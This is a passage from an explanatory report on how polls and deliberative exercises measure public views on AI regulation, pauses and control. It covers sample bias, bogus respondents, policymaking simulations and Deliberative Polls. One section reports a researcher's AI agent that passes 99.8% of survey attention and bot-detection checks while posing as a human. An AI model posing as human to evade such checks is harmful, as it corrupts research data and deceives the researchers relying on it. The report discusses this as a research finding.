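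Now suppose that non-users who join online panels are more relaxed about technology than non-users who don't, and only 60% of them support a pause. After the same weighting, the result is

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56%.

The weighted sample now matches the country on AI use, but its estimate is still off by 6 points. The weights give more influence to the panel's non-users, who are not typical of non-users elsewhere.

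Answers to the same questions about AI seem to vary with the sample. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific and to 1,099 people from Ipsos and other commercial panels. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. After weighting, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the commercial-panel sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel.

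The researchers used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity but not for education, income or experience of AI. In the Prolific sample, 64% of respondents had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the other sample. That difference in experience is an obvious possible explanation for the gap in attitudes, and a natural thing to adjust for.

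Pauketat and colleagues tested this by estimating how much of each gap came from measured differences such as age, politics and exposure to AI. On their index of how threatening people find AI, the Prolific sample averaged 4.47 and the other 4.72, a gap of 0.25. The measured differences explained −40% of it, meaning that they alone would have made the Prolific sample score about 0.10 points higher than the other sample. Adjusting for them would therefore widen the gap to about 0.35. The two samples differ in some way the survey did not measure, so weighting can't remove the gap.

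The comparison doesn't prove that 66% is the right figure, because the larger commercial panels also consist of people who signed up, although the researchers set quotas for education and income as well and got much closer to the census. But it gives a plausible reason for the 9-point gap in 2023 between the Rethink Priorities survey and YouGov's balanced version in support for a six-month pause. Such a gap would be expected if people on Prolific are less worried about AI than other people with the same education, income and party.

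### AI researchers and the public on the same questions

Groups can also hold different views, and then a poll of one doesn't show what the other thinks. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Both groups answered the same questions about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that could perceive and feel from its own point of view.

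| Statement about AI with subjective experience | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Developers should begin safeguards now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
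| Governments should never regulate it | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |

Each person saw seven of the 14 statements, chosen at random, so roughly 410 adults and 290 researchers answered each statement. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7.5 points. The gaps of 24 points on never building such systems and 25 points on immediate regulation are far too large to be due to chance.

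Most of the researchers wanted safeguards now, and they rejected the idea of never regulating these systems at least as firmly as the public did. They differed from the public on stopping development and on urgency. Both groups had almost the same expectations about when such AI would arrive, so their forecasts can't explain the difference. Researchers were less inclined to think such AI dangerous, which may explain part of it. They also have more to lose from a ban on their own field. The study can't separate the effect of greater knowledge from that of professional interest, and a legislator should be wary of assuming that either one explains the whole difference.

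The public's answers also depended on who would stop development. 41% agreed that developers should never build such systems, but only 31% agreed that governments should ban them. This is roughly what Rugg's experiment would suggest.

Two surveys of ordinary Americans differed by about as much as ordinary Americans and AI researchers did within one survey. Dreksler and colleagues found 31% of the public in favour of a ban, while the Sentience Institute found 66% in favour of banning sentient AI half a year later. The Sentience Institute left out people with no opinion before calculating its percentage. A similar adjustment to the 31%, counting only those who agreed or disagreed, raises it to 43% (31 ÷ 72), which is still 23 points lower. The remaining gap may be due to wording, since "sentient" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience", or to context, since the Sentience Institute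 asked its question among many others about the treatment of AI.

### Small groups and false members

Newspapers often look for expert opinion in a general poll by picking out respondents who say they work in the field. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey shows why this is risky. Bryson Gillette reports that 52% of respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, the highest share of any group it lists. But heavily regulated development had the most support among these respondents. Since both approaches had at least 52% support, some respondents must have backed both.

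Part of the problem is sample size. Bryson Gillette gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for all 2,000 respondents and warns that it is higher for subgroups. If 100 respondents said they worked in AI, the margin on the 52% would be about 10 points, which is too wide to support a headline saying that "most AI workers" wanted no restrictions.

Some of these people may also not work in AI, because opt-in surveys attract bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to collect the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people in November 2024 that included four claims almost certain to be false. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served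 on one of two rare icebreakers, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent made at least one of these claims.

A survey-taker hoping to qualify for a better-paid study has a reason to claim an unusual job. Suppose 40 of 2,000 respondents really work in AI, another 200 are bogus, and a quarter of the bogus respondents claim to work in AI. The "AI workers" subgroup will then have 90 members, 50 of them false. Since bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything, the subgroup would appear to support both unrestricted development and heavy regulation.

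Nobody has shown that this happened in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Some real AI workers may have approved of several policies in different senses, as many other respondents did. But Bryson Gillette also found that people who claimed the most experience with AI tended to have views similar to those of people who scored worst on the quiz about what AI can do, as one would expect if many of the claims were false or exaggerated.

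Bogus answers do much less damage to the main results. If a share *b* of the sample is bogus and a share *y* of those people say yes, then

reported support = (1 − *b*) × true support + *b* × *y*.

Suppose 10% of respondents are bogus and 80% of those answer yes. True support of 65% for a pause would appear as 66.5%, but a belief held by 3% of people would appear as 10.7%, more than three times the true figure. Bogus respondents can't account for the majorities for pausing or regulating AI unless panels are far worse than Pew found. Small shares, such as the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, deserve much more suspicion.

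Mercer tested three ways of removing bogus respondents. Trap questions catch people who make impossible claims. A commercial screening service, Sentry, tests people before the survey begins. Voter-file matching keeps only people whose name and address match a registered voter's.

| Method | Share of sample removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave a problematic written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
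| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Sentry | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | about 12% |

Hardly anyone answering truthfully would say yes to ten of the 15 questions, because many were about uncommon things. In an earlier Pew study, between 1% and 2% of people on probability panels gave that many yes answers to a similar set of questions. Screening with trap questions reduced the share in the opt-in sample to that level. Matching people to the voter file made the sample worse, because many honest people refused to give their address, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's.

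Trap questions removed fewer people than Sentry did and worked about as well, but they work only if honest people find them easy. The Harvard students' alien question combined an absurd claim with an instruction that contradicted the natural answer, so impatient readers could have failed it as well as careless ones.

### AI systems that take surveys

All these checks are designed to catch careless people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and gives coherent, plausible answers. It got past 99.8% of attention checks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines by asking for things a person could not do. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

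Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this conclusion treats three different problems as one. People may use a chatbot to help write their answers. Someone may give an agent a link to a survey and let it fill in the answers, which is what Westwood demonstrated. Or an agent may join a panel, build a believable history and keep taking surveys without the company noticing. In their view, only the last would threaten well-managed panels on a large scale, and nobody had yet shown it. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the result.

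One of the critics, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the critics' reply. Neither these ties nor the rejection makes the distinction between the three problems wrong. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study by Gordon and others that found no such infiltration yet. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in that study, called the analysis "rigorous".

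*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that a third of online survey-takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. This mostly concerns written answers, and a person who has a chatbot polish a comment may still give their own opinion when asked about pausing AI. Organised human fraud may do more harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found people trading advice on how to get into surveys, and buying and selling the accounts they needed.

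For the polls on AI from 2023 to 2025, human fraud is therefore a better-supported worry than autonomous agents. In data collected in November 2024, Pew classed only about 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, though it said it could have missed subtler ones. This evidence is weaker for 2026, because agents have improved a great deal since then and their operators have the same financial motive as human fraudsters. Panels that recruit by writing to randomly chosen addresses are much better protected, since neither a bogus respondent nor an agent can volunteer for them.

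## Answers given after briefing and discussion

In August 2025, 79% of Americans favoured making AI systems pass tests before anyone could use them to decide matters such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents had just read five arguments against the tests, and 59% to 69% had found each one convincing. The survey was a policymaking simulation, which gives people a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before asking whether they support it.

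Most polls on AI cover policies that respondents have barely considered, and a better sample doesn't solve that problem. A simulation addresses it by giving respondents material to read. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads a balanced briefing, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Both methods are meant to show what the public would think if it knew more.

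### Ten arguments about testing AI

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, ran the simulation with 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, took about 20 minutes.

Respondents first read what AI is, what it might do for medicine and the economy, and what has gone wrong with it, including biased decisions and stolen data. They also read that a government can either wait until a product harms someone or act beforehand, as it does with new drugs. Under the proposal, the government or an approved third party would test AI systems that make important decisions in areas such as banking, hiring and health insurance. They would check that each system followed the rules, protected data and did not treat some groups worse than others. A system that failed could not go into general use.

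Five pairs of arguments followed. The table gives the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | Government should wait for evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can develop its own tests faster | 64% |
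| AI errors have already cost people wages and homes | 84% | Companies are already liable for harm | 62% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers on purpose | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
| AI treats some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

Many people found the arguments on both sides convincing. In the first pair, at least 43% must have done so (83 + 60 − 100). The two sides differed more in how strongly they persuaded people. Between 33% and 47% called each argument for testing "very convincing", compared with 19% to 25% for those against.

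Since 69% of respondents found the argument about biased officials convincing and 79% favoured testing, at least 48% did both. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that officials will sometimes abuse the tests but that untested systems would do more damage. The 79% is therefore good evidence that support for testing persists after people hear the usual objections.

Some of that support was lukewarm, though. Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70% gave it more than 5. At least 9% of respondents therefore favoured the proposal but rated it no better than "just tolerable".

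The two sides had the same number of arguments, and the critics spoke last. But the case for testing included real episodes, such as a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes. None of the arguments against testing described anyone hurt by it, such as a patient who had to wait for a better diagnostic tool. Stories about people harmed by AI raised concern in an earlier experiment, so these episodes may have won support that a drier summary would not have.

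### The same proposals without the arguments

Respondents in the simulation gave a verdict only once, after the arguments, so the results can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports the nearest comparison, a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults that described similar proposals in a sentence or two. A questionnaire for later surveys in competitive states and districts, Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), gave respondents little background. A short introduction mentioned that people were debating whether to regulate AI, and the only answers were "favor" and "oppose".

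The table also includes an earlier simulation, which the researchers ran in February 2024 with 3,610 registered voters.

| Proposal | Simulation, February 2024 | Simulation, August 2025 | Short question, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit such AI once in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Create a federal AI agency | 74% | Not asked | 80% |
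| Seek a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked | 77% |
| Seek a treaty to ban autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Support for testing was almost the same with and without the arguments. Support for a federal agency was 6 points higher without them. Support for labelling deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or videos) was also 6 points higher without them, at 86% compared with 80% in August 2025. The arguments against those two proposals may have reduced support for them. But the surveys took place at different times and sampled different people, and the agency's description was longer in the simulation, so the arguments are only one possible cause.

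The choice of proposals also limits what the comparison can show. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the researchers chose questions for the short surveys about policies that majorities of both parties had supported in earlier surveys with briefings and arguments. This would have excluded a proposal that sounded good in one sentence but lost support once people heard the objections. The similar figures in the table therefore suggest that briefings made little difference for policies that were popular after a briefing, not that briefings rarely matter.

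Briefings don't remove differences between samples. The 2024 and 2025 simulations used the same arguments about testing, but people found each argument against it more convincing in 2025, by 3 to 10 points. Support for testing fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats and rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans. Opinion may have changed after President Trump took office, but the researchers had also switched panels and moved from registered voters to all adults.

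Giving the arguments to only a random half of one sample would have measured their effect directly. It would also have shown whether reading them made people more certain of their answers, which comparing the percentages in favour can't show.

### A treaty on highly autonomous AI

The 2024 simulation included a proposal much closer to the debate over pauses. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, two-thirds of the sample read that some experts feared large-scale AI systems with "a high level of autonomy" could escape human control and cause massive harm, while other experts thought these fears unrealistic. They also read that more than half of the AI experts in a survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

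Under the proposed international treaty, member countries would agree on rules to ensure that people could always shut down large-scale AI systems, and that the systems were secure against hacking and did not cause major unintended problems. A new international agency would inspect countries' projects to see whether they followed the rules.

Respondents read one argument for the treaty and one against it. The first, which 85% found convincing, was that AI problems cross borders and that powerful systems could "go rogue". The second, which 58% found convincing, was that inspectors could enter private businesses and that an international agency "should never have that much power". In the end, 77% favoured the treaty and 23% opposed it. Support was 84% among Democrats and 71% among both Republicans and independents.

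At least 34% of respondents found the warning about an overly powerful agency convincing and favoured the treaty anyway. This is some evidence that people can worry about concentrated control and still support international oversight. But the final question described only a treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs" and did not repeat that an agency would inspect companies, so some people may have supported the rules without wanting the inspectors. The 2026 short question left out the agency and got the same 77%, which could mean that people didn't mind the agency or that they had paid it little attention.

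Support for the treaty also looks stronger than support for international coordination in Fathom's survey, which was 49%. Fathom's question offered full American control of AI as the alternative, while people in the simulation could only support or oppose the treaty. The simulation gave people more information than an ordinary poll does, but its question had the same limits as any binary question.

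Concentration came up again in the proposal for a federal agency. One argument against the agency was that companies could lobby a single regulator more easily than several, and 61% found this convincing. Since 74% favoured the agency, at least 35% found the argument convincing but still favoured the agency. Both the federal and the international agency would have supervised developers rather than building AI themselves, so these results don't measure support for a single public laboratory.

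The weapons treaty would have imposed an actual ban on weapons that decide for themselves whether to fire, with a United Nations agency inspecting members' weapons. Support was 81% in 2024 and 74% in 2025, even though 54% to 64% of respondents found each argument against it convincing. The treaty banned one military use of AI, so a person could support it without wanting to limit how capable AI becomes.

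The August 2025 questionnaire repeated the experts' warnings about highly autonomous AI but included no proposal for dealing with it. Respondents in these two simulations therefore judged such proposals only in early 2024, before most people had used an AI agent.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling in the 1980s so that respondents would explain their opinions to strangers as well as read about an issue. He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, the lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a Deliberative Poll on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

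Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that YouGov interviewed 4,082 members of its opt-in panel in the United States, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 968 of them and put the other 389 in a control group, whose members would answer both questionnaires without discussion. 393 people took part, and 238 members of the control group completed the second questionnaire.

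The briefing set out 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with points for and against them, and an advisory committee checked it. The questions included whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. Participants met by video over a weekend in groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers and prompting anyone who had not spoken. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for all the participants.

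The control group is there because people may change their minds during those weeks for other reasons, such as a news story about AI. Researchers estimate the effect of deliberation by subtracting the change in the control group:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before).

If support for a rule rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, deliberation accounts for 7 of the 10 points. Without a control group, the organisers might attribute all 10 to deliberation.

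The comparison works best when the two groups lose similar kinds of people. About 41% of the invited Americans took part, while 61% of the control group finished. Giving up a weekend takes much more commitment than filling in a second questionnaire, so the participants may have been more interested in politics or AI than the control group. Comparing changes instead of final answers removes any difference in the groups' starting views, but people with more interest may also change their minds more readily.

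### What changed in the deliberations on AI

After the 2023 deliberation, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists ten national groups from 2023 to 2025, all of which became more positive, by between 1 and 12 points. These are changes among participants, before subtracting any change in a control group.

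In the United States and Spain, the share of participants agreeing that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, yet participants became more positive about AI overall. Some of the change may have come from using the technology, because the share of American participants who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two questionnaires.

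In October 2024, the lab and Meta held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Meta, 887 people took part in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants liked the idea of agents but wanted to stay in control. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks without their knowledge.

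Another forum on agents followed in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. Meta's partners included Microsoft, Oracle and the AI developer Cohere. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Pollsters who ask only whether people support AI agents can easily miss such conditions. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

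The deliberation closest to legislation was about the Colorado AI Act. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed the law's rules for AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The lab's summary, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, describes the topics and the groups but gives no figures for opinion before or after the discussions.

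With groups of that size, only large effects would be clear. If half of each national group supported a rule afterwards, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls would be

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 202 + 0.25 ÷ 273) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. For the Colorado groups it would be about 18 points. Asking the same people twice can make comparisons of changes more precise than this, but 52 participants are still too few to detect a modest shift among Coloradans.

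Since the event, Colorado has also postponed the law's effective date from February to the end of June 2026 and then replaced the law, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. Participants' views on particular duties may therefore apply to rules that no longer exist, but their reasons for wanting or rejecting such duties could still be useful.

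The next table compares the main exercises. "Positive impact" is the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Exercise | Who answered | What they learned about | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland simulation, February 2024 | 3,610 registered US voters | Treaty on large-scale AI and other proposals | Unknown; 77% favoured the treaty afterwards |
| Maryland simulation, August 2025 | 1,202 US adults | Testing AI and other proposals | Unknown; 79% favoured testing afterwards |
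| Chatbot forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries, plus 1,108 controls | How chatbots should behave | Positive impact up 4 to 9 points |
| Agents forum, October 2024 | 887 people in five countries | How agents should deal with users | Positive impact up 1 to 12 points |
| Colorado AI Act, October 2025 | 254 Americans, plus 340 controls | Rules for AI that makes decisions about people | No figures in the lab's summary |
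| Agents forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Uses of agents and safeguards | Positive impact up 9 points in the US |

A Deliberative Poll on AI in government had a similar result to the forums with companies. Participants discussed using AI to help decide where refugees should live, which unemployed people should enter a work programme and who should get parole. Support for using AI rose after they learned about these cases, according to an abstract published by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab. The researchers compared participants with a control group, which makes events outside the discussion a less likely explanation for the rise.

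### No verdict on a pause

None of these exercises had participants judge a pause in AI development, a ban on superintelligence or a plan to put the most powerful AI under one body's control. No title in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its own experiments, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, refers to such a proposal. The closest question about authority came from a November 2025 forum on AI-powered wearable devices, where 550 participants in the United States and India were asked who should decide "the rules or norms that govern this technology". Someone might want manufacturers to set the rules for wearable devices but a government or treaty body to control superintelligence.

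The growing optimism in the forums isn't a judgment on a pause either. Participants were discussing products they might use themselves, and a person can like a chatbot and still want laboratories to stop before they build something much more powerful. The Harvard audience that became more worried about extinction after an evening talk had heard a different kind of speaker on a different subject. These exercises don't show whether informed people would be more or less likely than others to support a pause.

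Another option is a citizens' assembly, whose members usually meet over several days or weekends and write joint recommendations. An assembly could work out the conditions for ending a pause, which a questionnaire has to fix in advance. But a recommendation that most members accept doesn't show how many changed their minds, or what similar people would have said without the discussion. To find out, the organisers would need to question members privately before and after, and put the same questions to a control group that didn't take part.

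### Who writes the briefing

The people who organise a deliberation decide what participants read, which experts they hear and which proposals they judge. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) raises this control as an objection to letting private companies run the software for public deliberation. The companies' design decisions can determine "how to frame trade-offs, and what counts as relevant information", and no voter has authorised the companies to make them.

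The forums with Meta partly support this objection. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 event, and the agenda covered how chatbots should behave but not whether companies should build more capable ones. Even if every argument in the briefing was fair, the event would have revealed nothing about what participants thought on the second question.

In its defence, the lab says that outsiders check its materials. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the briefing for the 2025 agents forum, and some of them also answered participants' questions. Reviewers can catch false claims and missing arguments, but they have less influence over a topic the sponsors have already chosen. Their approval is therefore better evidence that the answers are fair than that the agenda is fair.

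A large experiment offers indirect evidence on whether a Deliberative Poll's results depend on its particular briefing. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI chatbots about proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls, including the 2023 forum. A control group talked to a chatbot about travel. Average opinion among those who discussed the proposals tended to move in the same directions as in the original deliberations, though they never saw the organisers' briefings. Opinions in the control group did not follow that pattern.

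This makes it less likely that the original results came only from the lab's choice of materials. It isn't strong proof that the briefings were balanced, because the chatbots and the briefings could have left out the same things. In addition, more than half of the 65 proposals were about chatbots, a subject on which a chatbot may not be neutral.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the Deliberative Polls, but was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. This suggests that information may be enough to move the average, but that Democrats and Republicans may need to talk to each other to move closer together. If so, a Maryland simulation would reproduce part of the effect of a Deliberative Poll at much lower cost. But Hewitt and colleagues compared new conversations with old polls instead of randomly assigning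 people to a chatbot or a group discussion, so differences between the samples could also explain the result.

### Who turns up

About 33% of the Americans YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum were interested in spending a weekend discussing chatbot policy, and about 41% of those the organisers invited took part. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested and turnout had stayed the same, about 13.5% of the original sample would have taken part (0.332 × 0.406 ≈ 0.135).

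Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results apply to each country's whole population. They weighted the American results by age, gender, education and race. As with any poll, this doesn't correct for differences in interest in AI. Before the event, 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

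The organisers drew both the participants and the control group from people who had expressed interest, so comparing the two groups doesn't show whether participants resemble Americans in general. The groups could match each other and still differ from the two-thirds of Americans who were not interested. A better check would compare participants' first answers with those of everyone who declined, which is possible whenever the initial interview includes the main policy questions.

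People who had not used chatbots were generally more cautious than users before the forum, but the gap generally narrowed as both groups moved towards each other. Having too many users in the sample therefore distorts the final answers less than the initial ones. This holds only if non-users who did not attend would have moved in the same way, and people who avoid both chatbots and discussions about them may be harder to persuade.

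Adding places for participants would not necessarily bring in the people who decline. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether deliberation with software moderators can have some of the same effects as face-to-face deliberation, which would make it practical to involve far more people. It cites a 2004 proposal by Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin for a national "Deliberation Day", when people across the country would discuss the issues in small groups a few weeks before an election. Software makes such an event cheaper, but people who find politics tedious can still choose not to take part.

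The simulations require less of participants but have a similar problem. The response rate in August 2025 was 7.9%, even though everyone came from opt-in panels. A 20-minute questionnaire full of arguments probably also loses impatient people, who may be the least willing to accept a detailed regulation.

### How long the changes last

The effects of politicians' statements about AI and jobs had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues surveyed respondents again two months later. A weekend of discussion is a much stronger treatment than a few paragraphs, but its effects can also fade. In an earlier Stanford deliberation on reforming American democracy, support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50% to 65%. Three months later it was 58%, and the change from the starting point still differed significantly from the change in the control group.

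Whether it matters that the effects of a briefing fade depends on what the result is for. If the aim is to learn what people would decide with time and good information, it doesn't matter much that they later forget some of it. Forgetting the evidence a year later doesn't make a juror's verdict worthless. But a senator who wants to know how constituents will react to a vote on AI has to consider people who never attended the discussion, and even those who did may have returned to their earlier views.

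The forums also show that considered opinions can become outdated. Before the November 2025 forum, 38% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, and 47% did so afterwards. Even that was below the 50% recorded before deliberation in 2023. The share after deliberation fell from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025, a drop of 7.2 points, although the lab's 2026 report gives the drop as 9.7 points. Two years of experience and news seem to have lowered Americans' opinion of AI by about as much as a weekend of discussion raised it, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain because the samples were different.

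## What a reliable measure of public preferences would need

A study that corrected the main faults in existing polls on pausing AI would need about 7,350 respondents, three versions of the key question and a second interview a month later. Few AI surveys have met basic standards. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) analysed a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023. Only 18% of the surveys used probability samples, 17% of publications provided raw data, and 11% of questions included a "don't know" answer.

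### A question about a pause

To judge a pause, people need to know which systems it would cover, how long it would last, what would end it, whether other countries would join, who would enforce it and what it would cost. YouGov told its 2023 respondents how long the pause would last but not which systems it would cover. Verasight told its respondents that the pause would last until stronger regulations were in place, but not who would decide whether they were strong enough.

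Adding all this makes a question harder to answer. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same question twice in one survey and counted how many changed their answer. Almost nobody did when the question was about gender, but 53% did when they had to place themselves on a seven-point scale after a long preamble about environmental regulation. Seven answers leave more room for change than two, but across 11 questions, the ones that took longer to answer generally got less consistent answers. Pollsters should therefore describe the details of a pause in short sentences on a separate screen, and first test how long a small group spends on it.

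Everyone in the study could start by reading this:

> Some companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than any in use today. Congress is considering four ways to respond. A federal regulator would enforce any new rules by inspecting data centres and fining companies that did not comply.

A random half would then read that China and other countries with leading AI companies had agreed to the same rules and to inspections. The other half would read that no other country had agreed. The policies would follow in random order:

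- Keep federal law as it is. Companies may build these systems and decide whether to let the government test them. Dangerous faults may go unnoticed.
- Set safety standards. Companies may build these systems but may not release them until they pass the regulator's tests. New medicines and other products may arrive some months later.
- Set the same standards and slow development. The regulator also limits how much computing power companies may add each year. New products may arrive a year or two later.
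- Set the same standards and pause development. Companies must stop training more capable systems for two years, or until the regulator finds that people can control such systems, if that happens sooner. New products may arrive more than two years later.
- No opinion.

The slowdown and the pause both include the safety standards, so respondents can choose a pause without giving up rules, unlike in the AI Policy Institute pairings. Every policy also comes with a drawback. The delays are guesses, and the pollster would need people on both sides of the debate to agree on them.

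A follow-up question should ask supporters of the pause whether it should ever end, because someone who wants a permanent ban can only choose the pause. Another should ask people who answer "no opinion" whether they haven't thought about the issue, can't decide or dislike all four policies.

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer "no opinion" and middle options. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, left out a neutral answer because research by Jon Krosnick and colleagues had found that such answers let people avoid thinking. A pollster could offer "no opinion" to a random half of respondents and measure the difference.

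### A question about control

RAND asked whom people trusted to "manage and operate" AI, which combined two jobs, and its "none of the above" answer could mean several things. A clearer question would cover one decision and describe each body:

> Suppose a company wants to build an AI system that would outperform human experts at almost all work. Who should have the final say on whether it may do so? Tick every answer you could accept, then mark the one you like best.

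- The company itself
- A federal agency whose head the president appoints and the Senate confirms
- A board of scientists whom Congress appoints for fixed terms
- An international agency that includes the United States and China
- An international agency that includes the United States and its allies but not China
- A federal agency and an international agency, either of which could refuse
- Nobody, because no one should build such a system
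- Someone else (please say who)
- I don't trust any of these
- No opinion

Letting respondents tick every answer they find acceptable keeps the two international agencies from splitting their support. The option with two agencies shows whether people want control spread out, which a list of single institutions can't show. A companion question should ask who would own and run the system: competing companies, one government laboratory or one international laboratory.

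### Three forms of the pause question

The pollster would randomly assign each person to one of three forms. In the binary form, people would read only about the pause and say whether they supported or opposed it, knowing that current law would stay in force if Congress rejected it. In the pairwise form, they would choose one policy from each of the six possible pairs of the four policies. In the ranking form, they would put all four policies in order.

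All three question formats measure the share of people who prefer the pause to current law. If that share is about 60% in each, the format hardly matters. If only 25% then prefer the pause to safety standards in both the pairs and the rankings, the drop reflects what people want. The AI Policy Institute's pairings suggested such a drop, but the institute didn't test the same policies in another format.

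Comparing policies in pairs can also reveal guessing. Someone who prefers the pause to standards, standards to current law, and current law to the pause has given contradictory answers. There are 64 ways to answer six pairs, and only 24 of them fit a ranking of four policies, so people who answered at random would contradict themselves about 63% of the time.

A ranking hides such contradictions, because even someone who answers carelessly produces a valid order. In a YouGov survey of 1,082 Americans who ranked parts of their identity, about 30% appear to have answered at random. Showing the four policies in random order spreads careless answers evenly among them, but it also pulls each policy's share of first places towards 25%.

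To estimate how many people rank at random, the pollster can add a question with a known answer, such as ranking a household, a neighbourhood, a city and a state by size. If *c* is the share who get it right, the share *r* who answer at random is

*r* = (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − 1/24),

because one random order in 24 is right by luck. If 71% get it right, *r* is about 30%. Suppose 40% of all respondents rank safety standards first. Among people who took the task seriously, the share would be

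(0.40 − 0.30 × 0.25) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 46%.

This works only if people are equally careless in both rankings, so the two questions should be next to each other and about equally long.

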